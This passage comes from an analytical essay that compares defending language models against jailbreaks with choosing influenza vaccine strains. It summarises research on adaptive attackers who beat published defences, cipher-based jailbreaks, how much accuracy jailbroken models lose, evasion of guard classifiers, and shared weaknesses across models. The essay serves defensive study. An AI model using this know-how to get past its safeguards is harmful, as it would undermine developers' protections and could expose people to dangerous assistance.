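The harm from each success matters even more. If a jailbreak makes a chatbot swear, 220 successes may be tolerable. If it helps someone build a biological weapon, one success could be too many, and the developer can update the model only after that success. Some harmful projects require many conversations with a jailbroken model, which gives the developer more time to notice. When a few answers are enough, the developer has to protect the model against attacks nobody has seen yet. The time skilled red teamers need to find a first serious attack is then a more useful measure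 than the time the developer needs to fix one. In the final system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, finding the first serious attack took 30 hours.

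## Where does the comparison with vaccines break down?

Attackers search for weaknesses in a model, choosing what to try and learning from their failures. Influenza mutations arise by chance, and the variants that infect more people become common. Influenza therefore has no counterpart to the hours a red teamer needs to find a serious attack.

### Attackers search on purpose

Schrom, Kinzig and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in cybersecurity*, point out that pathogens and hackers both change faster than their targets, but that hackers can also test many attacks in private and launch only the best one. If an attacker writes 100 attacks, each with an independent 2% chance of working, there is an 87% chance that at least one works, and the model's developer may never see the ones that weren't launched.

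A flu variant becomes common only by spreading from person to person, so laboratories have a chance to track it while it is still rare. They could track subclade K, for example, when it made up less than 1% of European H3N2 viruses. Fitness models depend on these early measurements of a variant's share. A jailbreak that someone has perfected in private can go from no recorded uses to thousands very quickly, so forecasts based on current shares are less useful for attacks. They may still work for templates that people copy from public websites, because the popularity of those templates rises and falls more gradually.

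Attackers' private testing has limits too. Anyone attacking a commercial chatbot has to send the attempts to the developer's servers, where a run of failures can alert the developer. Attackers can avoid this by practising on a different model, but their attacks carry over only partly to the chatbot.

Attackers can also plan several steps ahead. Schrom and colleagues doubt that a series of mutations could produce anything with as many coordinated stages as the SolarWinds operation, in which intruders hid code in a software company's updates. A viral lineage has to survive every intermediate step, whereas an attacker can combine two ideas that fail separately. There is therefore less reason to expect next year's attacks to closely resemble this year's. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences and found that adaptive attackers beat most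 of them more than 90% of the time, though the attack success rates originally reported for most of those defences were near zero.

Two dimensions were enough to map 35 years of antigenic change in H3N2 influenza, but the set of possible attacks has no clear boundary. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, explain that researchers who attack image classifiers usually limit themselves to small pixel changes, but that almost any text might jailbreak a language model. A table of how models respond to known attacks can still help a developer choose among those attacks, but it can't show how different the next attack will be from them.

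An attacker may also need only one answer from a model, whereas natural selection favors viruses that make more copies of themselves. An average such as vaccine effectiveness is therefore a less useful measure for attacks than for flu.

### What escape costs a virus

Influenza can't change its surface proteins freely, because it needs them to infect cells and spread. *2019–2020 H1N1 clade A5a.1 viruses have better in vitro fitness* notes that the regions antibodies recognise overlap with the regions needed for these functions. A mutation that helps the virus escape antibodies can therefore make it reproduce less well. In H3N2, for example, one mutation added a sugar to neuraminidase, which helped the virus escape antibodies but slowed its replication. The mutation still became more common, so the benefit of escape may have outweighed the slower replication.

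Viruses can also recover some of the fitness they lose by escaping antibodies. *Influenza A virus hemagglutinin glycosylation compensates for antibody escape fitness costs* describes viruses that had escaped antibodies against HA and then grew without antibodies present. They soon acquired mutations that added sugars to HA and made up for the lost fitness. In *Epistasis reduces fitness costs of influenza A virus escape from stem-binding antibodies*, Lee, Raghunathan and colleagues (2023) found that interactions between mutations can reduce the fitness a virus loses by escaping antibodies against the HA stalk. Vaccines aimed at the stalk are attractive partly because escape there should weaken the virus, so this finding makes them somewhat less secure.

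### What a jailbreak costs an attacker

A jailbreak has to get past the safeguards and leave the model able to give a useful answer. The two attacks that Cunningham and colleagues tried on Claude Opus 4 lowered its score on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. Each question has four answer options, so guessing would score about 25%. The first attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second about half.

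Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, define this cost as

$$\text{tax} = \frac{U_0 - U_J}{U_0}$$

where U₀ is the model's accuracy with no safeguards to bypass and U_J is its accuracy on the questions it answers when jailbroken. By this formula, the two attacks on Opus 4 cost 56% and 34%.

Instructions for a weapon are hard to grade, so Nikolić and colleagues made models refuse ordinary mathematics and biology questions, whose answers are easy to check. They then tried eight kinds of jailbreak and found that the loss of accuracy ranged from almost nothing to 92% on school mathematics. The largest losses came from PAIR and other methods that substantially reword the request, probably because rewording can distort the problem. Attacks with similar success rates often reduced accuracy by very different amounts, so a developer can't infer the loss of accuracy from the success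 rate.

Studies conflict on whether jailbreaks reduce accuracy less as models improve. Nikolić and colleagues found similar losses for Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models and found that the losses fell steeply as the models became more capable. Averaged over five biology and science tests, the weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking time lost only 7.7%.

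The choice of attacks may explain much of the disagreement. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks used ciphers, which stronger models decode better. In a sample of transcripts, how well a model decoded the question correlated strongly with its accuracy (r = 0.79). Better decoding can't restore details that a rewording has removed. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might, which lowers the measured loss of accuracy. The extra thinking time helped Opus 4.6 too, so its small loss isn't due only to its being newer.

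Most of the 28 jailbreaks don't get past Anthropic's current classifiers. However, the one that evaded them best reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%, and its more evasive versions reduced accuracy no more than its other versions did. Influenza is different because antibodies recognise the same protein that the virus needs to infect cells. A guard classifier is separate from the model that writes the answer, so an attack can mislead the classifier without making the question any harder for the model. A guard that reads the main model's internal representation might work more like an antibody, because hiding a request from that guard could also hide it from the model.

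Jailbreaks may still reduce performance more on long tasks. The loss was 21.8% on the test that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that needed the least. In a preliminary test in which a version of Opus 4.6 worked as an agent, the average loss was 40%. Small losses can compound. If a model gets each step of a ten-step task right 90% of the time, it completes the task 35% of the time. If a jailbreak lowers its accuracy on each step by 7.7%, to about 83%, it completes the task only 16% of the time, unless the attacker can spot mistakes and try again. Zhu and colleagues tested only one family of models, on harmless questions, but advise developers not to rely on this loss when arguing that a model is safe.

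### Many immune histories, one model

Two people rarely have the same antibodies. *Mapping person-to-person variation in viral mutations that escape polyclonal serum* found that a single mutation can make some people's antibodies more than ten times less effective, but that different people are vulnerable to different mutations. Ferrets infected once with the same strain didn't vary in this way. *Age-dependent heterogeneity in the antigenic effects of mutations to influenza hemagglutinin* also found differences between age groups, partly because each generation has been exposed to different strains.

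This variety can stop a variant even when many people are vulnerable to it. If an infected person would infect R₀ others in a population with no immunity, and the variant can infect a share *h* of people, the average number of new infections is roughly

$$R = R_0\,h$$

If each case would infect two others in a fully susceptible population (an R₀ of 2), but only 40% of people are susceptible (an *h* of 40%), each case leads to 0.8 others on average and the outbreak dies out. Copies of one model don't differ in susceptibility, so an attack that works on one works on all of them, apart from random variation in the model's answers. Flu vaccination can also protect unvaccinated people by slowing the spread, but a jailbreak doesn't need to pass from copy to copy, so training against attacks has no equivalent benefit.

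Identical copies of a model make repairs easier, however. A developer can update every copy on its own servers at once, whereas many people never get a flu vaccine. But the developer can't update copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

### How different do two models have to be?

If separate models fail on different attacks, a mixture of models might limit the damage from any one attack. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested whether models fail differently, using 150 small models. They pretrained three models on each of 25 datasets, then made two safety-trained versions of each model, using the same examples in a different order. They collected 20 answers from each version to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and compared how often each prompt avoided a refusal.

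Twenty answers give only a rough estimate for each prompt, so even identical models wouldn't correlate perfectly. The researchers corrected for this by dividing the measured correlation *r* by the models' reliabilities:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}$$

A model's reliability ρ measures how well the two halves of its answers agree, adjusted to the full set of 20. For example, if the measured correlation is 0.76 and both reliabilities are 0.95, the corrected correlation is 0.80.

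| What the two models have in common | Corrected correlation | Prompts that nearly always work on one model and also do on the other | Leads of 10–20 points between attack templates that reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| Pretraining data only | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

Rerunning the pretraining had a much larger effect on which prompts worked than rerunning the safety training did. The best of 91 attack templates for one model was also the best for the other in 67% of model pairs that shared a pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs pretrained separately on the same data. A developer who pretrains a new model therefore needs to search for attacks again, even if the data and safety training stay the same.

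Differences between models from separate training runs offer little protection against strong attacks. The 10% of prompts that worked best on one model still worked about 93% as often on a model from another run. This evidence comes from models with at most 1 billion parameters and an automated judge that often mistook refusals for answers, although human labels showed the same pattern in four of the models.

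Models from different companies can come to share weaknesses if they learn from the same teacher. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, measured how many distinct attacks it takes to break a whole group of models. For *M* models, their measure is

$$\text{SAR} = \frac{k}{M}$$

where *k* is the smallest number of attacks that together break a chosen share of the group. If one attack breaks all eight models in a group, SAR is 1/8. If every model needs its own attack, SAR is 1. To estimate *k*, the researchers looked for an attack that broke as many models as possible, set those models aside, and repeated the search on the rest.

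| Group | Original models | After training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | After further training on Claude Opus 4.6's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, mostly Qwen | 3.3 attacks | 3.1 attacks | 1.7 attacks |
| Eight models from five developers | 5.4 attacks | 4.1 attacks | 3.8 attacks |

The figures are the average number of attacks needed to break every model. Some of the decline may have occurred because individual models refused less reliably, since fine-tuning can damage safety training. But in another group, of ten small models, SAR fell by 15.0% while the models' individual robustness fell by only 5.3%, so they had probably also become more alike. Switching to another company's model may therefore protect a user less than they would expect.

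### Sharing viruses and withholding attacks

Influenza laboratories exchange viruses, publish gene sequences and announce which strains they have chosen. This openness is fairly safe for seasonal flu because publishing the information doesn't help the virus evade the vaccine. But anyone can use a published jailbreak, and a published training set would show attackers which families of attack are missing from it. Developers have good reason for secrecy, but it prevents the shared surveillance that strain selection depends on.

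Some attack data does circulate. Zhu and colleagues got their jailbreaks from Anthropic's bounty programme, published research, and expert red teamers at the British and American governments' AI institutes, which have continuing partnerships with Anthropic. They published a short description of each attack and its results, but withheld the full templates. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues plan to release their code without the attacks. Chang and colleagues used prompts from public benchmarks and released each model's results, identifying the prompts only by ID number and source.

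These arrangements bring attacks to one developer or let researchers reuse old ones, but they don't give competing developers a common, current collection like the one WHO's laboratories maintain for influenza. Sharing results without the attack texts could still be useful, because comparisons between flu strains also rest on a table of results. But the results have to stay comparable, and Rando and colleagues note that developers often patch their models after someone reports an attack, without announcing the change. New results then can't be compared with old ones, just as titres couldn't be compared if a laboratory replaced its reference serum without telling anyone.

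### Earlier comparisons with immunity

*An Immune Inspired Approach to Anomaly Detection* (2009) traces artificial immune systems, a field of computer science that borrows from immunology, to the early 1990s. Schrom and colleagues describe a 1996 program that learned a computer's normal behaviour and responded to unfamiliar patterns, much as the immune system distinguishes the body's own cells from invaders. Earlier programs had looked only for known attacks. False alarms were the 1996 program's equivalent of autoimmune disease, and a later version required a second warning signal before acting, as some immune cells do.

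Recent work applies similar ideas to language models. *Test-Time Immunization* (2025) treats jailbreaks as pathogens. When its detector finds one, the system stores it with a refusal. It later trains the model on these pairs, adding ordinary questions to limit over-refusal. *From static to adaptive* (2025) bases a jailbreak detector on immune memory. *Agent-Native Immune System* (2026) matches four levels of biological immunity to six layers of defence for AI agents, including barriers that block some operations before the agent reasons about them.

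These systems mostly imitate how one body recognises and remembers an invader, and deal less with the population-level problem of choosing strains in advance. *Model Medicine* (2026) comes closer by proposing an epidemiology of AI models, which would study how jailbreaks spread between model families, but it describes this field as "largely conceptual".

The word "immunisation" can also suggest more protection than the training provides. Some developers of open-weight models use it for training meant to stop anyone from fine-tuning the model for harmful purposes. But Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* that this protection weakens substantially when the real attacker differs from the one simulated in training.

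Schrom and colleagues support comparisons with biology but identify several limits. Immune systems evolved to help animals reproduce, whereas computer defences must also be affordable and pleasant to use. The acceptable balance of errors differs too, since people tolerate some junk mail but object when a filter withholds a real message. Evolution makes small changes to what already exists, while engineers can redesign a system, as Anthropic did when it replaced separate checks on prompts and answers with one that reads both. The researchers recommend using the parallels to suggest general principles of defence, which people would then have to test in each field.

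Training also differs from vaccination in that developers have to supply the right response, whereas the immune system produces its own after a vaccine exposes the body to part of a virus. *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025), which trains models on false claims paired with corrections, warns that without clear labels the "vaccine" would become poison. Supplying the responses also lets developers teach the model to answer harmless requests that resemble attacks. Vaccine designers have much less control over what the immune system learns to ignore.

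Developers can also go back to the base model and retrain it on old and new attacks together, whereas a person's first flu infection can shape their immune responses for life. So the lesson that earlier vaccine doses can interfere with later ones applies mainly to developers who keep updating the same model.
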